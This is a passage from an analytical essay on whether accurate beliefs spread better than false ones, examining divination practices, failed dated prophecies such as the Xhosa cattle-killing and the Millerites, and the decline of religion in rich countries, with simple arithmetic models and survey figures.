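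The benefit of choosing at random depends on how caribou behave. If hunters visit their favourite of two valleys on 80% of trips and the herd has learned to stay in the other, they find it on 20% of trips. Choosing at random would raise that to 50%. But if the herd spends 80% of its time in the favourite valley whatever the hunters do, they could find it on 80% of trips by always going there, and choosing at random instead would reduce their catch by more than a third. Moore worked from an earlier description of the ritual and had no records of hunts to show that the directions were random, that caribou responded to hunters' habits or that hunters who used the bones caught more.

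The economist Peter Leeson argued in 2014 that the Azande oracle helped neighbours settle petty quarrels. A simple game shows how a random verdict could do this. Each of two neighbours can press a grievance or let it drop. If both press, they fight and each loses 6. If only one presses, he gains 6 and the other gets nothing. If both let it drop, each gains 2. Without an oracle, they may settle into each pressing 40% of the time, which gains them 1.2 each on average. If an oracle picks at random who should press and who should let it drop, and both obey, they gain 3 each on average and never fight. Neither can do better by disobeying alone. The one told to let it drop would lose 6 by pressing instead of getting nothing, and the one told to press would get 2 instead of 6 by letting it drop.

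The oracle's two-chicken procedure happens to suit this purpose. If each bird dies with probability d, whatever the question, a guilty verdict has probability d(1 − d), because the first bird must die and the second must survive. An innocent verdict requires the reverse, which has the same probability. A valid verdict is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, however strong the poison is, as long as both birds get the same dose.

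Leeson's evidence is that the theory fits Evans-Pritchard's descriptions. When the oracle named a neighbour as a witch, the accused usually blew water on the dead chicken's wing and said he had meant no harm, which ended the matter politely. But Leeson did not compare similar quarrels with and without the oracle. The Azande also used the oracle to judge accusations of adultery, where random verdicts would convict half of the innocent. For everyday decisions, random answers may do little harm. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle while he lived among the Azande and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

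Hong (2025), in *Divination*, reviews similar claims, such as the anthropologist Victor Turner's view that diviners among the Ndembu of Zambia brought hidden tensions into the open so that the group could deal with them. Hong argues that the social uses of divination depend on people first believing that it reveals the truth, and so cannot explain the belief. This objection is weaker against Leeson's theory than against most others. In the game above, a neighbour who doubted the oracle would still do best to obey it, as long as he expected the other neighbour to obey. Shared expectations could then keep the practice going after belief in it had faded, though they would not explain why people trusted the oracle in the first place.

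Neither theory applies to the Nuosu dreams, because predicting a baby's sex doesn't make a hunter less predictable or settle which of two neighbours should give way. At most, the predictions may comfort expectant parents, though they may worry families who want a son. Of the practices described here, dream prediction is the clearest example of a false belief that lasts without giving the group any advantage.

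### How divination lost ground

To expose a useless method, someone has to write down every prediction before the outcome is known and compare the results with guessing. If dreams predicted a baby's sex correctly 70% of the time, researchers would need about 50 births to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them from guesses. No one family will see that many births, but a busy maternity ward could record them within weeks. A fair test of rain prayers would compare droughts of the same length in the same season, with and without prayer.

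Hong and Henrich attribute the decline of divination partly to institutions that make such comparisons. Scientists run controlled trials and pool their results, which reduces the influence of unreported failures, and the public learns to trust those results over a neighbour's story. Hong and Henrich also describe a change in what people find plausible. Someone who has learned at school that illnesses have physical causes will dismiss a diagnosis from chicken bones without looking at any data. Most people who reject divination have therefore not tested it either. Their belief is accurate, but they hold it for much the same reasons that others believe in divination. It fits what they were taught, and they trust the people who taught them.

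Science spread to Japan and China partly through military pressure. After Western forces showed their superiority in the nineteenth century, both countries adopted Western weapons and later Western-style schools. Hong and Henrich suggest that this was cultural group selection, in which societies with scientific institutions conquered others or attracted imitators. That would support the group version of the assumption that true beliefs win out, but only indirectly, because Chinese reformers wanted the ships and guns that science had helped produce. The reformers also condemned divination, along with much else in traditional culture. Shi shows in *Warlords' Rainmaking* that progressive writers in the Chinese press after 1912 helped give military governors' rain ceremonies their reputation as backward superstition.

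The historian Keith Thomas found that many magical practices declined in England before people had effective solutions to the problems that magic addressed. Rainmaking can also persist despite better technology, as when Taiwanese officials joined a public prayer for rain during the drought of 2021.

Many Nuosu now prefer hospitals because the treatment seems to work and doctors can show them scans of what is wrong. Others go to a healer first, and local doctors complain that these patients arrive with more dangerous illnesses, such as appendicitis that has become acute. Some families use both at once, so when the patient recovers, they can still credit the ritual.

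## Prophecies that failed on a known date

Believers get little feedback on whether most religious doctrines are true, but anyone can check a prophecy that names a date. If a prophecy says the dead will rise on a certain day and they have not risen by that evening, it was wrong. If true beliefs win out anywhere in religion, they should do so when a prophecy can be checked this easily.

The Xhosa of southern Africa, the American Millerites and a small flying-saucer group near Chicago each waited for an event that did not happen. All of them eventually stopped expecting it to happen as prophesied, but this often took more than one missed date. Many of the disappointed kept or took up a related belief that a missed date could not disprove.

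### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse began to prophesy in Xhosaland, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. The historian Peires considers only one account of her vision reliable (*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, 1987). In that account, she met two strangers by a river who gave the names of men long dead. They told her that witchcraft had defiled the cattle, and that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the Xhosa slaughtered them all and stopped growing crops. Believers also expected that new herds would appear, the grain pits would be full and the old would become young again. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, ordered his people to obey.

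The Xhosa had just lost a war with the British, whose troops burned their crops and seized their cattle between 1850 and 1853. The new governor, Sir George Grey, was placing magistrates over their chiefs. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that had arrived on a Dutch ship in 1853, killed perhaps 100,000 of their animals. It had no cure, and some owners lost at least four fifths of their herds. The Xhosa commonly blamed such disasters on witchcraft or wrongdoing, and sacrifice was a normal response. Many had also heard from missionaries about the resurrection of the dead. The prophecy therefore combined ideas that people already found plausible.

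The disease also meant that owners had less to lose by obeying the prophecy. Suppose an owner values his herd at 10, and new cattle and the return of his dead relatives at 100. If his animals are healthy, slaughtering them is worth the risk only if he thinks the prophecy has more than a 10% chance of being true. If he expects disease to kill 80% of them anyway, he risks only 2, so any chance above 2% is enough.

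The movement's spread fits this reasoning fairly well. In *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, Peires (1986) shows that the killing generally followed lungsickness from district to district. Chief Anta, whose remote herds largely escaped infection, refused to take part. But almost all the Mfengu, allies of the British Cape Colony, also refused, even though they lost up to 90% or more of their cattle. Peires concludes that the disease was necessary for the movement but not sufficient.

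Some Xhosa owners killed cattle early because they expected to lose them, but the Xhosa also destroyed stored grain and left their fields unsown, which could not have protected any cattle. Some writers nevertheless treat the slaughter mainly as disease control. eNCA's *Colonial narratives* reports the historian JJ Klaas's argument that the slaughter was meant to halt the epidemic, and Daily Maverick (2025) published a similar argument.

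### Why the first missed date was not the last

Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When it did not happen, she and her uncle Mhlakaza blamed the people who had kept their cattle, saying that the new herds could not rise until the old ones were all dead. They kept the movement going through further disappointments in November, January and February, but it ended after a last one in May 1857.

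This excuse weakened the evidence against the belief, just as broken conditions did when supposedly bulletproof fighters died in Congo. A false prophecy of resurrection is certain to fail, so each missed date should multiply a believer's odds that the prophecy is true by q, the chance that nothing would happen on the day even if it were true. For a prophecy without conditions, q is 0, and one missed date refutes it. If the dead cannot rise while any old cattle live, and some are still alive, q is 1, and the missed date is no evidence. The table shows the confidence of someone who starts out 95% sure and applies the same q to every failure.

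| Chance of failure even if the prophecy is true (q) | Confidence after one missed date | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 86% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

Real believers did not calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows that people could stay confident through five failures without ignoring any of them. Their mistake would be accepting the condition in the first place. The condition also gave believers a reason to force unbelievers to comply. They tried to kill the unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, and the conflict came close to civil war.

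Chief Feni had opposed the killing from the start. When lungsickness broke out in his own herds in April 1857, he lost his reason to resist the prophecy and began to slaughter his cattle, even though it had publicly failed four times, including two months earlier in February.

### Who refused, and what they gained

The unbelievers were not generally more sceptical than their neighbours. Mjuza, the son of an earlier prophet, visited Nongqawuse, decided she was a fake and became one of her most determined opponents, yet he believed his own dead father would return. Another unbelieving chief later burned a woman to death for witchcraft.

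Peires finds a better explanation in the names the Xhosa used for the two sides. They called believers "soft", meaning that they put the common good above their own, and unbelievers "hard", a word that also meant stingy. Many of the leading unbelievers were wealthy men who had profited from trade with the colony. One of them, Soga, sold his meat when custom required him to share it. At least six of one chief's 28 second-rank councillors (21%) were unbelievers, compared with 5–10% of the chiefdom as a whole. These numbers are small, but if Peires is right, many people held the accurate belief because they had more to lose by holding the false one.

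Historians usually put the losses at about 400,000 cattle and 40,000 people. Peires accepts both figures, but neither comes from a count. He takes the cattle figure from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended, and the death figure from a newspaper and a bishop, though he adds that both agree with his own estimates. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. Bradford and Qotole (*A great debate*) and Ashforth (*The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory*, 1991) write only that tens of thousands died. At least 40,000 more people left home to look for food, and the colonial government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to settlers and its African allies.

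Peires's widely repeated estimate that 85% of Xhosa men were believers is less secure. He derived it from the fall in the male population of seven chiefdoms during 1857, assuming that the men who stayed were mostly unbelievers. Those chiefdoms were among the worst affected, so the share for all Xhosa could well be lower.

Unbelievers often kept their wealth, and some came out of the famine well off and invested in ploughs and wagons. Being right eventually benefited them, but mostly because people who had been wrong died or fled. An unbeliever's welfare also depended on his neighbours' judgement, because believers might kill his cattle and the country's ruin hurt him too.

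*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay that uses the case in an argument about AI, claims that the belief died with the community it destroyed. The Xhosa survived as a people, but belief in Nongqawuse's specific promise did die out. The wider hope that the dead would return and renew the world did not, and it was older than Nongqawuse. Around 1819 the prophet Nxele told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, and tried to raise the dead from a cavern beneath a rock. He failed and later drowned, but in 1856 many Xhosa still expected him to return.

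Some of that hope also outlasted the famine. Nongqawuse's followers had awaited a redeemer called Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One. Peires quotes a late nineteenth-century prophecy that his reign would begin after a time of quarrels within families. That prophecy set no date and did not require anyone to kill cattle. The name is now a common Xhosa title for Jesus.

### The Millerites and the heavenly sanctuary

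William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Bible. The Book of Daniel says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read each day as a year, started counting from a Persian decree about Jerusalem that he dated to 457 BC, and assumed that the cleansing meant Christ's return to purify the earth. Since 2,300 − 457 = 1,843, he expected Christ to return between March 1843 and March 1844.

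After that period had passed, his followers noticed that the calendar has no year zero, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844. One of them, Samuel Snow, settled on 22 October, which he took to be the Jewish Day of Atonement that year. Some farmers left their crops in the fields. When nothing happened, the followers had no unmet condition to blame, unlike the Xhosa.

Miller estimated that he had about 50,000 followers, and other estimates are higher. Nobody kept a membership roll, so nobody knows how many left after what became known as the Great Disappointment. Many returned to their old churches or gave up religion. Miller admitted that he had been wrong about the date, but he still expected Christ to return soon until he died in 1849.

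A small minority kept the date but reinterpreted the event. The morning after the disappointment, a farmer named Hiram Edson concluded that the sanctuary in the prophecy was in heaven and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work there on 22 October. Edson's associates developed this into the doctrine that Christ has been examining the records of believers' lives ever since. Nobody on earth could see whether this had happened, so an uneventful 22 October was no longer evidence against the prophecy. In the table's terms, the new doctrine raised q from 0 to 1.

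This minority numbered perhaps a hundred in the late 1840s. When it organised as the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863, it had about 3,500 members, at most 7% of Miller's estimate of his following. Today the church reports more than 22 million members, which implies average growth of about 5.5% a year since 1863.

Some early Adventists went on setting dates for Christ's return after others had stopped. Joseph Bates, one of the church's founders, suggested 1851. Ellen White, whose visions guided the group, told members to stop setting dates, and her view prevailed. The church still teaches that Christ will return soon, a claim that no particular year can confirm or refute.

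Removing the testable claim may have let Seventh-day Adventism survive, but it doesn't explain the church's growth. Other Millerites founded the Advent Christian Church, which also expects Christ's return without naming a date and is still tiny by comparison. Seventh-day Adventists built schools and hospitals and sent missionaries all over the world. Most members now live outside North America, and few converts in Brazil or Kenya can have joined because they found Edson's explanation of 1844 a relief.

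### Dorothy Martin's flying saucers

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, announced that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

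They wanted to test an idea that Festinger soon developed into the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily accept that it was false. If fellow believers support him, he may keep the belief and try to convert others, since each convert makes the belief seem more likely true.

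The book reported such a result. When no saucer came, Martin received a message early on 21 December that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters now telephoned newspapers with the news. Like Edson's claim, the new message could not be disproved, because no one could tell a cancelled flood from one that was never coming.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers and flying-saucer magazines of the time to dispute almost all of this account. Kelly argues that the group recruited energetically before the date and collapsed soon after it, and that the people studying it influenced its behavior throughout.

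Kelly's evidence that the group recruited before the date is strong. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent a letter announcing the prophecy to more than fifty editors. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that no one had published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Martin also claimed in the spring of 1954 that she had received messages telling her to spread the word. The psychologists interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, which the psychologists treated as part of a period of little recruiting. They presented the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of a new effort to convert people.

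Some of Kelly's other examples are less clear. He cites notes from 18 and 19 December that describe vigorous recruiting, but by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected. Festinger and his colleagues could count that as the first failure, although moving the starting point this way makes their theory harder to test.

There is damaging evidence that Riecken interfered with the group. Martin called him "Brother Henry" and told him that he was God's favourite son. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead's answer, that he had given up too much to be able to doubt, became a famous illustration of the theory. Riecken then went back in and declared that his faith was restored. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that,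 and nobody can know whether she would have written it without him.

Kelly is less convincing when he claims that the believers simply abandoned their beliefs. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted up while their bodies stayed in Oak Park. These remarks were retreats, as Kelly says, but Laughead's also reinterpreted the prophecy in a way that nobody could check. Neither of the Laugheads is known to have formally recanted.

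The dated prophecy did disappear. Martin moved away, took the name Sister Thedra and spent decades teaching messages she said came from space. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction, or of the claim that the flood had been cancelled, in 24 volumes of Martin's teachings. Within about two years of the failure, Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Some of her later followers seem to have known nothing about the flood prediction.

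*When Prophecy Fails* attributed the group's break-up to outside pressure. Martin fled because she feared being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. These pressures could explain why the members scattered, but not why Martin never revived the prophecy once she was safe.

All three psychologists had died before Kelly published, and replies so far have been brief. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes The Debrief, which accepts that Kelly exposed ethical breaches but reports that not everyone thinks he has completely overturned the study. Many laboratory experiments also support cognitive dissonance, so the theory could be sound even if its most famous example is not.

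Later field studies mostly support Kelly on recruiting. By his account, researchers who watched a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s did not find the predicted surge in recruiting, and a failed prophecy left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. The early Adventists don't fit the theory well either. For several years after 1844, many of them believed that God had closed salvation to outsiders, so they made little effort to convert them.

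### What survives a missed date

A belief can lose its testable part without anyone planning it. Suppose that after a failed prophecy, 100 groups of believers set a new date and another 100 expect the same event at no particular time. If each missed date breaks up half of the remaining groups that set dates, only about three of them will be left after five more dates, while the other 100 groups will have faced no such test. A later observer will find mostly undated beliefs, even if the people who hold them are no more cunning or gullible than the rest.

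This process happened on a small scale when White's policy prevailed over Bates's 1851 date. Martin's later teaching that nobody could know the hour is another example, and the undated hope for the Broad-Chested One is a looser one. In each case, feedback helped to eliminate a false claim but could not test the belief that remained, just as it could not test the creeds of the religious communes.

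Jehovah's Witnesses show that this is only a tendency. They have predicted the end of the world several times and still have millions of members. Kelly cites two studies in which failed predictions reduced their recruiting, but evidently not by enough to destroy such a large organisation.

The surviving beliefs may have lasted because they were older and more widely shared, rather than because they were untestable. The Xhosa had honoured their ancestors long before Nongqawuse, the Millerites were Christians before they heard of Miller, and most of Martin's circle already believed in messages from space. When a prophecy fails, people may return to what they believed before. Edson's heavenly sanctuary is the best evidence against this explanation, because believers adopted this new doctrine when the old one failed.

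Three episodes cannot show how often each outcome occurs. People remember the Xhosa because the disaster was so large, the Millerites partly because one branch grew into a world church, and Martin because psychologists were observing her group. Groups that quietly broke up right after their prophecy failed leave few records. In a separate review, Kelly re-examined five cases that an influential 1985 article had used to show that religious groups survive failed prophecies. Two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could establish what became of a fourth. A better study would list dated prophecies before they came due and follow every group that made one.

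## Religious decline in rich countries

Religion has declined in rich countries as education and science have spread. This is the strongest evidence from religion that true beliefs win out, because people seem to have given up false beliefs as they learned more. But these countries also became safer and built welfare states, and either change could have weakened religion without anyone weighing the evidence for its claims.

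### How far religion has declined

The world as a whole has barely become less religious. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates, from more than 2,700 censuses and surveys, that 75.8% of people identified with a religion in 2020, down from 76.7% in 2010. Of the 1.9 billion people who did not identify with one in 2020, about 1.3 billion lived in China.

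The share of people without a religion rose by at least five percentage points in 35 countries, including 13 points in the United States and 17 in Australia and Chile. Surveys of adults under 55 in 117 countries and territories found that 3.2 people had left religion for every person who was raised without one and later joined. According to Christianity Today's *Most Who Switch Religions End Up with None* (2025), more than a third of adults in Spain and more than a quarter in Germany, Sweden and the UK are former Christians who now have no religion.

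Religious affiliation tends to be lower in countries that score highly on the United Nations' Human Development Index. The pattern fits the assumption that true beliefs win out, but the index combines education with income and life expectancy, so it can't show which of the three matters. Some highly developed countries, such as Israel, are also still religious.

The sociologist Jörg Stolz and three colleagues looked for a common sequence of religious decline in surveys from 111 countries and territories. As one of them explains in Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025), they compared adults under 40 with older adults. Younger generations first attend services less often, then consider religion less important, and finally stop identifying with a religion.

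Senegal is at an early stage. 78% of its older adults attend services weekly, and younger adults are 14 percentage points less likely to do so, yet almost everyone identifies as Muslim and considers religion very important. Denmark is at a late stage. Few Danes of any age attend regularly, but 79% of older adults still belong to a religion, and adults under 40 are 26 percentage points less likely to belong to one.

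A single survey can't show whether young people will become more devout as they age. According to Nuffield College, Stolz and his colleagues therefore also examined 17 countries with at least five waves of surveys. But most of their evidence compares age groups at a single point in time. The sequence doesn't fit Israel or several post-communist countries, and it is unclear whether India and Muslim-majority countries will move beyond the early stage.

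### Whether the United States has levelled off

*Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who identify with a religion fell from 83% in 2007 to 77% in 2014 and 71% in 2020. It has barely changed since, and is now 70%. PRRI (2026), a polling organisation, also found little change over the past year.

The share of Americans with a religious affiliation has been stable in recent years, and fairly few people have gained or dropped one. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans’ Religious Lives Haven’t Changed Much in Recent Years* (2026) compared the answers that 5,835 adults gave in 2020 and 2025. About 6% had gained an affiliation and 6% had dropped one. Among people born in the 1990s, 11% had gained one and 10% had dropped one.

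The gap between generations suggests that the decline has slowed rather than ended. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* reports that 83% of the oldest adults identified with a religion in 2025, compared with 56% of people aged 18 to 24 in a 2023–24 survey. If 1% of adults die each year, 83% of them religious, and the same number of new adults replace them, 56% of them religious, affiliation falls by 0.27 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six years. A survey of several thousand people could easily miss a change that small.

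Between 2007 and 2020, religious affiliation fell by almost a percentage point a year, more than three times as fast as it has fallen since then. The decline was faster because people of all ages were becoming less religious as they got older, which they have since stopped doing. The youngest adults are about as religious as people a few years older, which some commentators took for a revival. But Pew Research Center notes that many of these young adults still live with their parents, and that earlier groups of young adults became less religious as they aged.

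### More schooling, less religion

If accuracy explains the decline, people should leave religion because they learn things that count against it. Some of the best evidence on education comes from Canada, whose provinces raised the school-leaving age at different times. Using these changes, the economist Daniel Hungerman estimated in 2014 that an extra year of school made people about four percentage points less likely to identify with a religion. Because the law kept these pupils in school, the result is unlikely to be due to less religious people choosing more education.

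Hungerman's result is good evidence that schooling reduces religious affiliation, but not that scientific knowledge is the reason, because an extra year of school can also lead to higher wages, different friends and a move to a city.

The timing of the American decline is a problem for this explanation. Gallup found that 70% of Americans belonged to a church or other congregation in 1999, nearly as many as the 73% in 1937, even though schooling and science had advanced greatly in between.

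The sequence that Stolz and his colleagues found also fits the explanation poorly. Someone who leaves religion because its claims seem false has no obvious reason to stop attending services long before they stop identifying as religious. The researchers argue that people give up services first because services take time and resources, while a religious identity may require very little. However, their three stages don't include belief in God, so private doubt could come before all of them.

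Science may matter more because it gives people alternatives to religion. Stolz told the interviewer Kalina Anguelova that sick people once made pilgrimages to be healed and now have medicine, so they can still pray but have less need to. On this account, religion can decline without anyone discovering that pilgrimages don't work. True beliefs still contribute indirectly, because medicine works better when doctors understand disease. Some of the Nuosu who now prefer hospitals to healers may have made the same change.

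### Safety from poverty and disaster

Stolz also mentioned insurance and the welfare state. The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart developed this argument in 2004, proposing that people who grow up expecting to survive illness, unemployment and old age feel less need for religion. This could explain why the United States stayed more religious than other rich countries, since its welfare state is less generous than most in western Europe.

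Disasters offer a better test than comparisons between countries, because they make people less secure without changing what they know about science. Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia surveyed the same New Zealanders before and after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Religious affiliation rose slightly among people affected by the earthquake but fell in the rest of the country. This supports the idea that insecurity can draw people to religion, though a sudden shock may not have the same effect as a slow change over several generations.

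The rich Gulf states are harder to explain. They provide generous benefits to their citizens, but Pew Research Center's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020* notes that native-born residents almost always identify as Muslim. Some may do so without believing, because leaving Islam there can bring legal trouble or a break with their families.

### What children see their parents do

Henrich's idea of credibility-enhancing displays suggests another explanation. Children who never see their parents make sacrifices for religion have less reason to think their parents are sincere about it. This fits the stages of decline well. If one generation stops going to church, the next sees less commitment and cares less about religion, and the one after that may see no point in belonging.

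In 2021 Will Gervais and colleagues tested several explanations of disbelief on about 1,400 Americans. People who had seen few displays of faith while growing up were the most likely to be unbelievers. A habit of analytical thinking, which should matter if people reason their way out of religion, was a much weaker predictor. However, the participants described their childhoods from memory, and unbelievers may remember their parents as less devout than they were.

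This kind of decline can continue after its original cause has gone. Suppose that 80% of churchgoers' children grow up to attend church, compared with 10% of other children. If 60% of parents attend, 52% of their children will, and 46% of their grandchildren. Attendance will keep falling towards 33% even if nobody learns anything new about religion and society stays the same in every other way.

This explains how a decline can pass from parents to children, but not why the first parents stopped attending. There is also little data from different countries on how often parents pass on their religion.

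### Police, pensions and poor relief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norenzayan suggested that societies built on belief in watchful gods might eventually give way to large secular ones that supervise people well enough by other means. Police can then replace a punishing god, as in the earlier example of the trader. Churches also used to provide much of the schooling, health care and poor relief that governments now provide.

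Governments can displace religious charity. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found in 2007 that American churches cut their charitable spending by about 30% in response to the New Deal, the federal relief and public works programmes of the 1930s. But church membership stayed high for another sixty years, so churches did not quickly lose members when the government took over part of their work.

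Communist governments went further by suppressing religion as well as taking over its work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, religion revived along with nationalism in countries such as Russia and Georgia. The revival suggests that people don't permanently lose interest in religion when secular institutions replace it. But many of those institutions also broke down in the 1990s, and people became poorer and less secure, so the revival is consistent with both this explanation and the previous one.

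The two are hard to separate anywhere, because a public pension is a secular institution that also makes people secure. Based on the earthquake evidence, security better explains how the decline began, and parents' example may explain why it continued. Schooling seems to have an effect of its own, but nobody has shown how much of that effect comes from learning that religious claims are false.

### How a religion can lose converts and still grow

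Religious people have more children on average, and most children keep their parents' religion. Pew Research Center estimated that in 2010–15 Christian women had an average of 2.7 children and women without a religion had 1.7. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. For every 100 adults under 55 who grew up Christian, 17.1 had left Christianity and 5.5 people from other backgrounds had joined, leaving 88.4 Christians.

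Let F be the number of children per woman and r the number of adult members for each person who grew up in the group. If the children grow up in their mother's group, its size changes over one generation by a factor of about

(F / 2.1) × r

A group that loses members by conversion therefore still grows if r is greater than 2.1/F. The table applies this to Pew's estimates.

| Group | Children per woman (F) | Adult members per person who grew up in the group (r) | Size after one generation, starting from 100 |
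|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 1.00 | 148 |
| Christians | 2.7 | 0.884 | 114 |
| No religion | 1.7 | 1.167 | 94 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 0.902 | 69 |

The number of Christians grows by 14% in a generation, even though three people leave Christianity for every one who joins. People without a religion gain more from conversion than any other group, a net 17 people for every 100 who grew up without a religion, but their number still shrinks by 6%. They would need a net gain of about 24 per 100 to avoid shrinking.

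A religion can gain members while its share of the world's population falls. World fertility was about 2.5 children per woman, which implies growth of about 19% in a generation, so the Christian share falls. Pew's figures show that the number of Christians rose by 122 million between 2010 and 2020, while their share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points. The number of people without a religion still rose, by 270 million, in the same decade. Low fertility can take decades to reduce a population. China's fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1990s, but its population kept growing for another thirty years.

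These world averages combine very different places. A European church with the same losses but 1.6 children per woman would shrink by about a third each generation. The number of Christians worldwide would stop growing if their fertility fell below about 2.4 children per woman and their losses stayed the same. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* notes that the world could become more religious in the short to medium term, because the most religious countries have the highest birth rates, and less religious later if those countries follow the same path of decline.

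Births matter even more for some small groups. The Amish, a traditional Protestant group in North America, win very few converts, but their population doubles about every twenty years because women have around six children on average and roughly 85% of those children stay Amish. The Shakers, who were celibate and depended on converts and adopted children, have almost died out.

### Early Christian growth

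A religion can also spread widely without ever converting crowds. Rodney Stark, one of the sociologists who wrote about communes, started from a guess that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about six million, a tenth of the Roman Empire, in 300. Earlier scholars thought that mass conversions must have produced such growth, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recounts. Stark pointed out that growth of 40% a decade would be enough:

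1,000 × 1.4²⁶ ≈ 6.3 million

Growth of 40% a decade is about 3.4% a year, so a congregation of 100 would need to add three or four people a year, including its own children. At that constant rate, there would have been about 7,500 Christians in AD 100, 218,000 in 200 and 1.2 million in 250. Four fifths of the total growth would have come in the last fifty years.

The estimate depends entirely on its first and last numbers, and neither comes from a count. Hopkins (1998) adopts both as arbitrary benchmarks in *Christian Number and Its Implications* and warns that most ancient statements about Christian numbers express attitudes rather than accurate information. Christian leaders may also have counted occasional visitors and people who still sacrificed to pagan gods.

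The historian Bart Ehrman doubts the figure of 1,000 and thinks the movement began with about 20 people soon after Jesus died. To reach six million by 312, it would then have had to grow by 56% a decade. Ehrman also stresses that any such rate is an average. Mass conversions may therefore have happened, even though Stark's arithmetic shows they weren't necessary. According to Ehrman, most historians of the period found Stark's reasons for the growth less persuasive than his arithmetic.

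Stark noted that the Mormon church had grown since the nineteenth century at almost the same rate as early Christianity, a match that Ehrman finds rather convenient for Stark's argument. But if the comparison is even roughly right, a religion doesn't have to be true to grow this fast, because Mormons and other Christians disagree about whether Christianity lost the true faith after the apostles, and they can't both be right.

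### Whether people left because religion was false

Figures on affiliation overstate the loss of belief, because many people without a religion still believe in God. In Brazil 92% of them do, and in Sweden 10%, according to Deseret News (2025). The Swedish figure shows that belief can largely disappear among people without a religion, but not that evidence persuaded them to give it up. If people leave because they feel safe, or because their parents seldom went to church, a true religion would lose members in the same way as a false one.

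Researchers could test whether true beliefs have an advantage by comparing how fast different religious beliefs decline. If evidence drives the decline, belief that the earth is only a few thousand years old should fall faster than belief in an afterlife, especially among people who have studied geology and are no richer or safer than their neighbours. The history of doctrine gives this some support. Evidence led the Catholic Church and many Protestant churches to accept that the earth is ancient and that species evolved, which scientists could investigate, but these churches still teach the resurrection of the dead. Prophecies that named a date similarly ended when the date passed and the predicted event had not happened.

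Accurate beliefs may have weakened religion less directly, by helping countries to cure diseases, grow more food and become rich. But people in rich countries also have fewer children, so the world's secular populations depend on people continuing to leave religion.

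## The debate over how closely accuracy and adoption are linked

The religious cases leave little doubt that false beliefs can spread widely and last for centuries, but scholars disagree about what this implies for beliefs in general. Some argue that religious convictions are a special kind of attitude, so their success is weak evidence of how well ordinary factual errors spread and last. Others argue that people check claims carefully unless a mistake would be harmless to them. Scholars also dispute whether some false beliefs help the people who hold them, and whether a belief's success is ever evidence that it is true.

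The evidence best fits the view that true beliefs have a large advantage where mistaken people soon find out and suffer the consequences, and a small advantage elsewhere. Some of the remaining disagreement is more about which attitudes to call beliefs than about how people behave.

### Whether religious convictions are factual beliefs

A factual belief guides action in all settings and gives way to evidence. *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates this with beer in a fridge. Someone who looks in and sees beer can't help believing it is there, and she stops believing it if the beer is gone the next time she looks. The belief guides whatever she does about beer. It also shapes her imagination, so when she pictures a thirsty guest opening the fridge, she pictures the guest finding the beer.

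The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014) that typical religious convictions differ from factual beliefs. According to him, people partly choose these "religious credences", keep them in the face of evidence and act on them mainly in religious settings. Believers can also elaborate on them freely and accept changes to them from religious authorities. If he is right, the spread of false doctrines is weak evidence that false factual beliefs spread. A doctrine such as the Trinity would be competing with other marks of group membership, and its accuracy would hardly matter to its success.

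Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested whether ordinary people recognise this distinction. They ran three studies, with 344, 388 and 328 participants, in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In each country they used the local language and a pair of verbs that roughly match "think" and "believe".

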